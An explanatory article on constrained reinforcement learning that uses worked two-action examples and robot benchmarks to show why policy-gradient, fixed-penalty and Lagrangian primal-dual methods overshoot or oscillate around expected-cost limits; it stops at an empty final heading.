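# Safe reinforcement learning with a limit on expected cost: why policy-gradient methods fail to stay feasible

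## What does it mean to keep expected cost below a limit?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent also incurs costs, which represent things like collisions or overheated motors, and its designer sets a limit that the average cost must not exceed. Researchers usually model this as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). For large problems, they mostly use algorithms that change the agent's behaviour in small steps along a gradient. These algorithms often produce agents that exceed the limit during training, and sometimes at the end of it. How much that matters depends on what the limit applies to.

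### Policies, returns and gradients

At each time step, the agent observes a state and picks an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action (the Markov property). One run from start to finish is an episode. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ.

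The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.90. A policy's expected reward, J_R, is the average return over all the episodes it could generate. The value of a state is the same average over episodes that start in that state. The advantage of an action is how much higher the expected return is when the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards, compared with following the policy throughout.

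A single state and two actions are enough to give these quantities numbers. Suppose each episode consists of one choice. The risky action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1; the safe action brings neither. The policy has one parameter, and it picks the risky action with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)),

so θ = 0 gives p = 0.5, θ = 2 gives p = 0.88 and θ = −0.85 gives p = 0.30. The expected reward J_R is simply p, and so is the value of the only state. The risky action has advantage 1 − p and the safe action −p.

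The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of θ raises J_R fastest. It is each action's advantage times the gradient of that action's log-probability, averaged over the states and actions that the current policy produces. In effect, a step in this direction makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. In the example, the formula reduces to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.3. The agent can estimate the gradient from a batch of episodes without a model of its environment, which is why the method scales to robots and neural networks.

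### Adding the limit

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard form of the constrained problem. Alongside the reward there is a cost, and J_C is the expected cumulative cost of a policy, computed just as J_R is but with costs in place of rewards. The task is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d,

where d is the limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to cause all the trouble.

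A limit on expected cost lets a designer state the required level of safety directly, for example "at most 0.3 collisions per episode, on average". The alternative is to subtract a penalty for each unit of cost from the reward and run an ordinary algorithm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the level of safety the designer wants. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

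In the two-action example, J_C and J_R both equal p. If d = 0.3, every policy with p ≤ 0.3 is feasible, which corresponds to θ up to about −0.85. The best feasible policy has p = 0.3 and an expected reward of 0.3.

### The limit applies to an average

Under that best policy, seven in ten episodes have a cost of 0 and three in ten have a cost of 1, which is more than three times the limit. The policy is still feasible because its expected cost is 0.3. With costs this spread out, an engineer who averages the costs of ten episodes will get a figure above 0.3 about 35% of the time.

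A policy can also meet a limit on expected cost while rare episodes far exceed that limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks for comparing algorithms, is built around budgets for expected cumulative cost. The native limit in the paper's comparison is 25. If a policy's episodes cost 10 with probability 0.9 and 160 with probability 0.1, its expected cost is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 160 = 25, which meets the limit.

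The average also runs over situations. The experiments in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) include a simulated task called Point-Button, for which the paper plots the expected cost from each state in a batch. With the limit on the overall expectation satisfied, half of the states still violated the safety constraint when taken one by one. (The batch inevitably contained some states from which no policy could have met the constraint, so a better policy would not have rescued all of that half.)

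Finally, the average is taken over time. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues construct a small control problem in which the state should stay at or below zero. The best controller under a limit on the sum of the states lets the state rise above zero at the second time step, because negative values at other times offset it. A different controller keeps the state below zero throughout.

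Designers who care about the bad episodes can use a different constraint. Ray and colleagues list several from earlier work: a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold, a cap on the expected cost over the worst fraction of episodes (the conditional value at risk), and a separate limit for each state. For the policy that costs 10 or 160, the expected cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 160, so a cap of 25 would rule the policy out.

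A limit on expected cost is strictest when costs are never negative and d = 0, because the average can then meet the limit only if practically every episode has zero cost. For this reason, *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets a tolerance of zero for the algorithms it compares, and reports a safety probability as well as the usual averages. Li and colleagues use the same fact when they suggest counting only the amount by which a state exceeds its bound, so that states within the bound can't offset states beyond it. When d is positive, the average can meet the limit even if some episodes exceed it.

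### Three demands on training

The definition of a CMDP specifies the best feasible policy but doesn't cover the policies that an algorithm tries before reaching it. Each training update produces a new policy, called an iterate. "The method satisfies the constraint" can therefore mean that the last iterate is feasible, that the cost averaged over all of training is at most d, or that every iterate is feasible. The table applies each reading to a made-up training run of the two-action example, with d = 0.3 and four updates.

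| p after each update | Final policy feasible? | Average over training feasible? | Every iterate feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | yes | no (0.6) | no |
| 0, 0.6, 0, 0.6 | no | yes (0.3) | no |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | yes | yes (0.2) | yes |

A feasible final policy is enough when training takes place in a simulator and only that policy is used in the real world. A thousand simulated crashes use only some computing time. Ray and colleagues observe that most of the successes of reinforcement learning have relied on such simulators. They expected this to change because some problems, especially those where AI systems interact with people, have no sufficiently accurate simulator, so training would have to take place in the real world.

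The average over training is the right measure when all costs land on the same bill. A warehouse robot that breaks 0.3 cheap parts per episode over 1,000 episodes has broken about 300 parts, and the owner has little reason to mind whether they broke early or late. Much of the theory also concerns averages. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, bound the violation only after averaging over iterates, so slack at one update cancels excess at another, and the second run in the table would count as perfect. That is a statement about a policy drawn at random from the run; an engineer who deploys the last iterate gets p = 0.6. (The cost regret that Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, use as a yardstick avoids the cancellation by adding up the excesses alone.)

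The strictest demand is the natural one for a physical system. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and could damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. Being more careful later in training would not undo an earlier injury. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the benchmark of Ray and colleagues, calls for algorithms that are safe even while learning, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The same demand makes sense wherever training may stop without warning and the current policy is then deployed.

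Even this requirement limits only the expected cost. If every iterate of the warehouse robot's policy has an expected cost of 0.3, every iterate is feasible, but the robot still breaks about 300 parts. That may be acceptable for broken parts, but for injuries the designer would want d at or very near zero, or one of the stricter kinds of limit.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A Markov decision process with no cost limit always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it picks one fixed action in each state, and that is optimal from every starting state. With a cost limit, the optimal policy may have to choose some actions at random, and it may depend on the starting state.

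The two-action example shows the first failure. Of its two deterministic policies, "always safe" earns no reward, and "always risky" has an expected cost of 1, which makes it infeasible. The best policy chooses the risky action at random with probability p = 0.3 and earns an expected reward of 0.3.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) illustrates the second failure with an example, restated here in terms of cost, that has two states, left and right, and in which only the first step counts. An agent on the left can stay, for a reward and cost of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent on the right can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The limit on expected cost is zero. If 80% of episodes start on the left, the agent can move right in a quarter of them and still meet the limit. If only 60% start on the left, it can move right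 in two thirds of them. The best behaviour on the left therefore depends on how often episodes start on the right, even though the agent's choice on the left has no effect on those episodes. Because the limit applies to the expected cost over all episodes, the cost the agent can incur in one state depends on the cost it incurs in the others.

The agent needs little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run average rewards and costs in finite problems with K limits, the agent never has to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* similarly proves that, for discounted returns, some optimal policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic one. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

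Some designers still prefer a deterministic policy, because it is hard to explain to a customer or an accident investigator that the system acted as it did because of a random draw. But as the blog post shows, requiring determinism can reduce the reward by as much as the difference between the best policy and the worst, and checking whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

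### A linear program over frequencies

Once randomisation is allowed, the problem becomes much easier, provided that the states and actions are finite in number and the transition probabilities are known. The trick is to stop treating the policy as the unknown and to solve for how often the agent does each thing. Let q(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. These shares add up to 1. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of them, so the whole problem takes this form:

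- maximise the sum of q(s,a) × reward(s,a) over all states and actions;
- keep the sum of q(s,a) × cost(s,a) at or below (1 − γ)d;
- for each state s, make the total share of s equal to (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the share that flows in from all state-action pairs;
- keep every q(s,a) at or above zero.

The factor 1 − γ appears because the shares add up to 1, while the discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). The condition on each state ensures that some policy could produce these frequencies. Everything here is linear in q, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly and exactly. Dividing q(s,a) by the total share of state s gives the policy. In the two-action example, q has two entries, p and 1 − p, and the program is "maximise p subject to p ≤ 0.3".

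One coin is enough because some optimal solution of the linear program lies at a corner of the allowed region, where the number of non-zero entries is at most the number of constraint rows. The program has one row per state plus one for the cost limit. Each visited state needs at least one non-zero entry, which leaves room for just one extra action. The standard reference for this approach is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), first published in 1999.

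A robot arm with continuous joint angles has no finite table of states, and its transition probabilities are usually unknown. Milosevic and colleagues note that linear programming struggles to scale to such problems. Researchers therefore go back to searching over θ. The allowed frequencies form a convex set, so the straight line between any two feasible points stays feasible. But Ding and colleagues prove that in some CMDPs the set of feasible θ is not convex, and J_R is not concave in θ either.

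In the two-action example, which has one parameter, the feasible set is a half-line and the problem does not appear. It can appear when there are two decisions. Suppose each episode consists of two successive choices between a risky and a safe action, with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 only if it takes the risky action both times. Without discounting, the expected cost is the product of the two probabilities of taking the risky action. At θ = (4, −2) it is 0.98 × 0.12, or about 0.12, well below a limit of 0.3. It is the same at (−2, 4). Halfway between them, at (1, 1), each probability is 0.73 and the expected cost is 0.53. An agent that chose between the first two policies by tossing a fair coin before each episode would keep the expected cost at 0.12. But a gradient method moves θ itself, and the straight line from one safe setting to the other passes through policies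 that break the limit.

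## Why does an ordinary policy-gradient step leave the feasible region?

An ordinary policy-gradient step follows the gradient of J_R, which is computed from the reward advantages of actions and doesn't depend on their costs or on the limit d. The algorithm would compute the same step if the designer lowered d from 0.3 to 0.1 or removed the limit.

### One step across the limit

In the two-action example, the policy with p = 0.29 is feasible and corresponds to θ = −0.895. Many algorithms use the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient so that the length of a step reflects the change in action probabilities rather than in parameters. With one parameter, this means dividing the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to θ. Here the Fisher information and the ordinary gradient both equal p(1 − p), so the natural gradient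 is 1 for every p. A step of size 0.1 raises θ to −0.795 and p to 0.311, which is over the limit.

The largest step that would have kept this policy feasible is 0.048. Calculating it requires the limit, the current expected cost and how fast the cost rises with θ. Smaller steps only delay the violation. With steps of 0.01, the policy exceeds the limit at the fifth update. Nothing then returns the policy to the feasible region. If the algorithm keeps taking steps of 0.1, p reaches 0.5 after nine updates and 0.9 after 31.

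A step towards higher reward can also lower expected cost, as when a robot that learns to walk faster also learns to fall less. For small steps, the change in expected cost is the dot product of the step with the gradient of J_C. But at the best feasible policy, if the cost limit prevents a higher reward, the reward and cost gradients point the same way. Otherwise, some small step would raise reward while lowering cost, and the policy would not be the best feasible one. The reward gradient therefore points out of the feasible region at the policy where training should stop.

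To keep each policy feasible, Achiam and colleagues define an ideal update that picks the highest-reward policy among those that are both feasible and close to the current one. This update requires the algorithm to work out the expected cost of a policy it has not yet run from data gathered under the old one, so their method uses an approximation.

### A fixed price on cost

A simpler and very common fix is the penalty mentioned earlier. The designer chooses a fixed weight λ on the cost, and the agent maximises J_R − λJ_C. In the two-action example, this objective is (1 − λ)p, and its natural gradient is 1 − λ.

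With λ = 0.9, the natural gradient is 0.1 instead of 1, so the policy still moves towards p = 1, but a tenth as fast. With λ = 1.1, it moves towards p = 0 and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. With λ = 1, reward and penalty cancel in every episode, so every policy scores zero and the gradient vanishes. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 then stays there, well over the limit. No fixed λ makes the policy settle at p = 0.3 unless it starts there.

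The limit d doesn't appear in this objective either. Writing the penalty as λ(J_C − d) doesn't change the gradient, because λd is a constant.

### The scalarization fallacy

It is tempting to blame the choice of price, but λ = 1 is the correct price in the example. The standard theory of constrained optimisation works with the Lagrangian, which here is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.3).

For each λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian over p is 1 − 0.7λ when λ is at most 1 and 0.3λ when λ is above 1. The correct λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, minimizes this maximum. It is λ = 1, where the maximum is 0.3, the reward of the best feasible policy. Minimizing over λ therefore gives the correct multiplier and the best feasible reward, but it doesn't identify the policy, because at λ = 1 the Lagrangian equals 0.3 for every p between 0 and 1.

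*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can solve the constrained problem by finding the right weight for the cost, subtracting the weighted cost from the reward, and running an ordinary algorithm on the result. Once the weight is fixed, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained problem has only stochastic solutions, that deterministic policy can't solve it.

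The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains where the argument for a fixed penalty weight fails. The constrained optimum maximises the penalised objective at the correct weight, but when that optimum is a randomised policy, infinitely many other policies maximise it too. The post compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with equal probability. Every strategy then has the same expected winnings, including "always rock", but only the equal mixture is safe against an opponent who can adapt. Similarly, only p = 0.3 would remain a good choice if the weight could change in response to the agent's behaviour.

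The failure also occurs in problems with more than one step. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) extends the post's left-right example to count later steps, with a discount factor of γ = 1/4. If 7/9 of episodes start on the left, the only optimal policy stays or moves right with equal probability. The penalised agent always moves right when the penalty weight is below 2 and always stays when it is above 2. At exactly 2, all its policies tie.

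The linear program for finite problems shows why this is typical. The best achievable reward, plotted against the limit d, is a curve made of straight pieces that get flatter as d grows. The correct Lagrange multiplier at a given d is the slope of the curve there. The slope is constant along each piece, so the same multiplier is correct for every limit on that piece and can't be used to select one of them. A small change in the multiplier moves the agent to one end of the piece or the other.

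### Trade-offs that bend the wrong way

A fixed penalty weight can fail more badly than this. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example from outside reinforcement learning: minimise cos x while keeping the cost, sin x, below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. As sin x rises from 0, cos x barely falls at first, then falls steeply as sin x nears 1. Any weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, which exceeds any limit below 1, and any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which uses none of the allowed cost. At a weight of exactly 1, these two endpoints tie and every point between them does worse.

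With the correct Lagrange multiplier, the constrained optimum ties for the best score in the two-action example, but it never does in this one. If the limit is 0.3, the correct multiplier is about 0.31, and the constrained optimum then has the worst score of all values of x.

An agent that can use every randomised policy doesn't face such a curve, because mixing the two extremes would do better than the points between them. A policy with limited parameters may be unable to represent that mixture, as with the two successive choices at the end of the previous section. For a neural network, nobody knows in advance which case applies. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking the curve's shape near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

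### When a fixed price works

A fixed penalty coefficient λ works when each extra unit of cost adds less reward than the one before. Suppose that, instead of choosing between two actions, the agent chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, with cost a and reward 2a − a². The best speed is then 1 − λ/2, so λ = 1.4 gives a speed, and therefore a cost, of exactly 0.3. This solution is unique, and a small error in λ causes only a small error in the cost. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that in a convex problem the constrained optimum also solves the penalised problem at the correct λ, and that it is the only solution if the objective is strictly convex.

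Adding entropy to the objective bends a straight trade-off in the same way. Entropy measures how random a policy is; for two actions it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). If the agent earns a bonus of τ times the entropy, the best policy at price λ is

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, a Lagrange multiplier of 1.085 gives p = 0.30. The table lists the best policy's expected cost for several values of the multiplier.

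| Price λ | Two actions | Two actions with entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | Choice of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.085 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The designer still has to find the right Lagrange multiplier, and when the entropy bonus is small, a slight error in the multiplier changes the policy a lot. With τ = 0.01 the right multiplier is 1.0085, and a multiplier of 1.02 cuts p to 0.12. A large bonus makes the policy less sensitive to such errors, but it also makes the agent act at random in states where one action is plainly better. Ding and colleagues add an entropy bonus and a small quadratic term in the multiplier, and prove that exactly one pair of policy and multiplier solves the modified problem. That pair solves the original problem up to an error that shrinks with τ.

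Moskovitz and colleagues mention one more exception, a limit close to the lowest or highest cost any policy can have. In the two-action example with d = 0, any penalty weight above 1 leads to the right policy. A large penalty may therefore work well for a designer who wants no collisions, if the agent can still learn the task under it.

### The Circle task

Achiam and colleagues tested fixed prices on simulated robots. In their Circle task, a robot earns reward for running anticlockwise along a wide circle, but it is supposed to stay inside a strip much narrower than the circle. If the robot is at position (x, y) with velocity v, its reward at each time step is

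v · (−y, x) / (1 + |distance from centre − r|),

where r is the radius of the circle. The numerator grows with the speed of circling and the distance from the centre, and the denominator reduces the reward for straying from the circle. The robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step at which it is outside the strip. There are no walls, so only the cost tells it where the strip ends.

In the Ant-Circle version, the robot has four legs, the circle has a radius of 10, and the strip extends 3 units on either side of the centre line. An ant that ran round the whole circle at a steady speed would be outside the strip about 80% of the time. Over a 500-step episode, its cost would be about 400, or about 150 after discounting, compared with a limit of 10. The reward-only algorithm in the comparison, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), learned behaviour that exceeded the limit.

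Achiam and colleagues then ran TRPO with a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 per unit of cost. The cost included an extra term for the predicted risk of leaving the strip soon. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, presumably by mistake, since that would reward the robot for leaving.) In Ant-Circle, with a penalty of 1, the ants collected reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, they avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

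The jump from one extreme to the other probably has a different explanation here than in the two-action example. An ant can earn some reward by circling inside the strip at almost no cost, so earning nothing isn't the best policy under any penalty. More likely, the ants learned to avoid moving before they had learned to run, and the gradient then couldn't move them away from that policy. The experiment doesn't rule out that some penalty between 1 and 5 would have worked, but it shows how narrow the useful range can be, since the two penalties that failed differ only by a factor of five.

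### Fixed weights in a driving model

A more recent experiment found that fixed weights could make compliance worse than before training. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model that takes in images and text to plan a car's path. Its reward was a weighted sum of scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and a mix of other aims such as progress and comfort. They tried equal weights, and weights that put 80% on the drivable area, where the model was weak.

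On real scenes from a difficult test set, the model stayed in the drivable area in 79% of cases before this training. After training with fixed weights, it did so in 63% to 77% of cases, while progress along the route improved in all four runs. Versions that adjusted the weights during training reached 89% and 93%, still short of their 99% target.

Part of the problem is that the weight a designer sets may differ from the one that acts on the policy. The training method compares several attempts at the same scene and divides their scores by the spread within the group. Girgis and colleagues show that dividing after the scores are combined changes each component's effective weight. Normalising each score separately avoids this, and with 80% of the weight on the drivable area it gave the best of the four fixed-weight results, 77%, which was still below the starting point.

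### The cost of searching for a price

Even where a suitable penalty coefficient exists, the designer usually has to find it by trial and error. The right value depends on the units of reward. If the risky action brought a reward of 2 instead of 1, the critical coefficient in the two-action example would double. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the search by training a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. They started with one coefficient that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly halved the interval. They needed seven complete training runs to get within one percentage point of the target.

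Each training run in a search for λ can break the cost limit, so the search is only suitable for a simulator. The λ found there may also be wrong for the real robot, whose costs and rewards differ somewhat from the simulated ones. Usually, the algorithm instead adjusts λ during training, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

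## Why do Lagrangian methods overshoot and oscillate?

If an algorithm starts λ at zero and adjusts it during training, λ can reach the right value only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so some overshoot is unavoidable. Whether the policy then settles or keeps oscillating depends on the shape of the trade-off between reward and cost.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

In general form, the Lagrangian is

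L(θ, λ) = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J_R. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy.

In practice, the algorithm moves both variables a little at a time, θ uphill on L and λ downhill. The slope of L in λ is −(J_C − d), so a downhill step adds a multiple of J_C − d:

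- policy step: θ ← θ + α × (natural gradient of J_R − λJ_C)
- multiplier step: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The floor at zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for incurring cost. In optimisation theory, θ is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable, so researchers call this a primal-dual method.

The standard implementation is PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues included in their benchmark. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of episodes and ignores any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set ratio, often 20%. At each update, PPO-Lagrangian runs the current policy, averages the episode costs and adjusts λ. It then estimates a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C for each action and runs PPO on A_R − λA_C. Many implementations also divide this difference by 1 +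 λ so that a large multiplier doesn't inflate the step. The 20% ratio restricts how far the policy moves in one update, regardless of the effect on expected cost.

### The multiplier rises only after a violation

λ equals η times the sum of J_C − d over all updates since λ was last zero. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) therefore interpret the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements.

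Learning λ therefore requires exceeding the cost limit. In the two-action example, the policy can stay at p = 0.3 only if λ = 1. With η = 0.01, λ rises from 0 to 1 only after the excess cost has added up to 100, for example after 500 updates with an expected cost 0.2 above the limit. A larger η reduces this total proportionally, but no positive η makes it zero.

The delay also makes the cost overshoot below the limit. While the expected cost is above the limit, every update raises λ, so λ peaks as the cost returns to the limit. The policy then keeps moving towards lower cost, and λ starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit. If costs are never negative, λ can fall by at most ηd per update, and not at all when d = 0, whereas a policy with a high expected cost can raise it much faster.

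The policy also takes time to respond. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues measured this in a small problem with three locations. The agent had to spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitored locations, and otherwise as much time as possible at the third. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every location. For given multipliers, however, the agent at one of the monitored locations should leave if that location's multiplier is below 1, and stay if it is above 1 and higher than the other multiplier. In a primal-dual run of 400,000 short episodes, the multiplier passed 1 at about episode 382,000, but the policy switched only at about episode 390,000, because the agent had to relearn how to behave under the new multiplier. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the later correction larger.

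### Circling the optimum

In the two-action example, J_R and J_C both equal p, and the natural gradient of J_R − λJ_C is 1 − λ. If the steps are very small and both variables move at the same rate, the updates become

dθ/dt = 1 − λ,

dλ/dt = p − 0.3.

The only resting point is p = 0.3 with λ = 1, which is the correct solution. To see whether the policy gets there, consider the quantity

H = log(1 + exp(θ)) − 0.3θ + (λ − 1)²/2.

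The slope of H is p − 0.3 in θ and λ − 1 in λ, so its rate of change over time is (p − 0.3)(1 − λ) + (λ − 1)(p − 0.3), which is zero. H therefore stays constant while λ is positive. Its only minimum is at the solution, so a run that starts anywhere else follows a closed curve around the solution, like a frictionless pendulum, and never converges to it.

Near the solution, p − 0.3 is about 0.21 times the difference between θ and its best value, so θ oscillates like a weight on a spring. Each oscillation takes 2π/√0.21, or about 13.7 time units.

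Training usually starts with λ = 0. If the initial policy is feasible, λ stays at zero while p climbs to 0.3, and H is then 1.11. At the turning points λ equals 1, so log(1 + exp(θ)) − 0.3θ must be 1.11, which gives θ = 1.22 or θ = −3.61. Every such run ends up on the same cycle:

| Time since p first reached 0.3 | p | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 11.2 | 0.03 | 1 |
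| 15.9 | 0.30 | 0 |

The policy's expected cost equals the limit twice per cycle, but λ is then 0 or 2 instead of the correct value of 1, so the policy overshoots. By the time λ reaches 1, the policy is at one of its extremes. Its expected cost exceeds the limit for about 41% of the cycle.

Real algorithms take steps of finite size, which makes the oscillation worse. If the algorithm computes both steps from the current θ and λ, each joint step follows the tangent to the closed curve. Because H is convex, this step always lands on a larger curve. With both step sizes at 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 15% per round. Steps of 0.01 cut this to about 1.5%, but each round then takes ten times as many updates. The policy spirals outwards until λ reaches its floor of zero, which keeps the policy near the cycle in the table. If the multiplier step instead uses the cost of the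 newly updated policy, the outward drift disappears, but the policy still circles the solution.

The size of the swings depends on how fast λ moves relative to the policy. If λ moves ten times as fast, p swings between 0.17 and 0.45, and if it moves a tenth as fast, p swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a published primal-dual method on a problem identical to the two-action example, with 0.3 as the best probability for the risky action, and the policy oscillated over the 1,000 updates. Their step sizes were 1.39 for the policy and 0.063 for the multiplier, so the calculation above implies that the policy swung between almost always and almost never choosing the risky action. Their own method, which adds regularisation, converged on the same problem.

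Oscillation is not inevitable, however. In the earlier choice of speed, with reward 2a − a² and cost a, the policy step becomes da/dt = 2 − 2a − λ, and the term −2a acts as friction. Starting from a = 0.3 and λ = 0, the speed after t time units is

a = 0.3 + 1.4t·exp(−t).

The cost rises to 0.82 after one time unit, then falls back towards 0.3 without going below it, so it overshoots once and does not oscillate. The overshoot remains because λ has to rise from 0 to its correct value of 1.4, and the excess cost over the whole run adds up to exactly 1.4.

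### The ant that learned to run

In their 2017 experiments with simulated robots, Achiam and colleagues compared their own algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), with a primal-dual method. They used the same trust-region policy step for both, so the main difference was how each set the multiplier. CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update, while the primal-dual method adjusts its previous λ by η(J_C − d).

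In the Ant-Circle task, the four-legged robot roughly satisfied the limit for the first few hundred updates. At around update 350 it learned to run, and its expected cost spiked. Achiam and colleagues attribute the spike to the new skill, which raised the correct value of the multiplier λ faster than the algorithm could adjust λ. A robot that can barely move rarely leaves the strip, so a low λ keeps it within the limit. Once it can run, leaving the strip brings much more reward, and the old λ is far too low.

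In this task, λ can also rise much faster than it falls. An ant running round the whole circle would have a discounted cost of about 150, compared with the limit of 10. With η = 0.01, which Achiam and colleagues used, that would raise λ by about 1.4 per update. An ant with no cost would lower λ by only 0.1 per update, so it would take about 14 such updates to undo one increase.

Starting λ high and letting it come down might avoid the overshoot. Achiam and colleagues tested this with λ = 1,000 in their two tasks with a simple point-shaped robot. The robot respected the limit but could lose a substantial part of its reward. The limits in these tasks were 5 and 0.1, so with η = 0.01, λ would take 20,000 updates to reach zero in the first task and a million in the second, even if the robot incurred no cost. A high starting value also might not have helped the ant, because λ may have come down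 by the time the ant learned to run.

The primal-dual method usually ended with a policy that met the limit. It might have done better with more tuning, since Achiam and colleagues tried only two values of η, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. The cost plotted in their curves for the ant includes the predicted risk of leaving the strip, so it is higher than the true cost. The curves are also averages over ten runs, which can hide oscillation because one run may be above the limit while another is below it.

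### Zero duality gap

Researchers often justify Lagrangian methods with a theorem from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). For any λ ≥ 0, the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies is an upper bound on the reward of the best feasible policy, because the Lagrangian subtracts no net penalty from that policy's reward. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that reward.

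Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero under three conditions:

- rewards and costs are bounded;
- some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare (the Slater condition);
- the agent can use any randomised policy.

The duality gap is zero even though J_R isn't concave in the policy. The proof shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit d. The visit frequencies that policies can produce form a convex set, so for the best policies at any two limits, there is a third policy whose frequencies are exactly halfway between theirs. Its reward and cost are also halfway between theirs, so it satisfies the halfway limit. The best reward at that limit is therefore at least the average of the best rewards at the other two, which makes the function concave. Together with the Slater condition, this concavity implies that the duality gap is zero.

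The Slater condition also keeps the correct multiplier finite. Ding and colleagues (2022) prove that it can't exceed the reward the safer policy gives up divided by that policy's margin below the limit. In the two-action example, "always safe" gives up a reward of 0.3 and has a margin of 0.3, so the bound is 1, which equals the correct multiplier. If costs are never negative and d = 0, no policy has a margin and the bound doesn't apply.

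A neural network can't represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues extend the result to networks that can approximate any policy closely. The gap is then small and shrinks in proportion to the approximation error. They concede that most networks in the literature don't meet this condition, because those networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

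The theorem equates two numbers, and neither depends on what an algorithm does during training. In the two-action example both are 0.3, so the gap is zero, but p still swings between 0.03 and 0.77. Paternain and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that repeatedly finds a nearly optimal policy for the current λ and then updates λ. Their convergence result bounds the value of the Lagrangian at the λ the algorithm reaches, which establishes that this λ is good but not that the accompanying policy is feasible.

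Their experiment used a grid in which an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved for the best route exactly at each λ. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, it shrank more slowly, towards a small nonzero value. The agent learned to take the safe bridge both times. But this is an easy test, because the limit is close to the lowest possible cost, and in that situation even a large fixed λ can work.

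### Averages and mixtures

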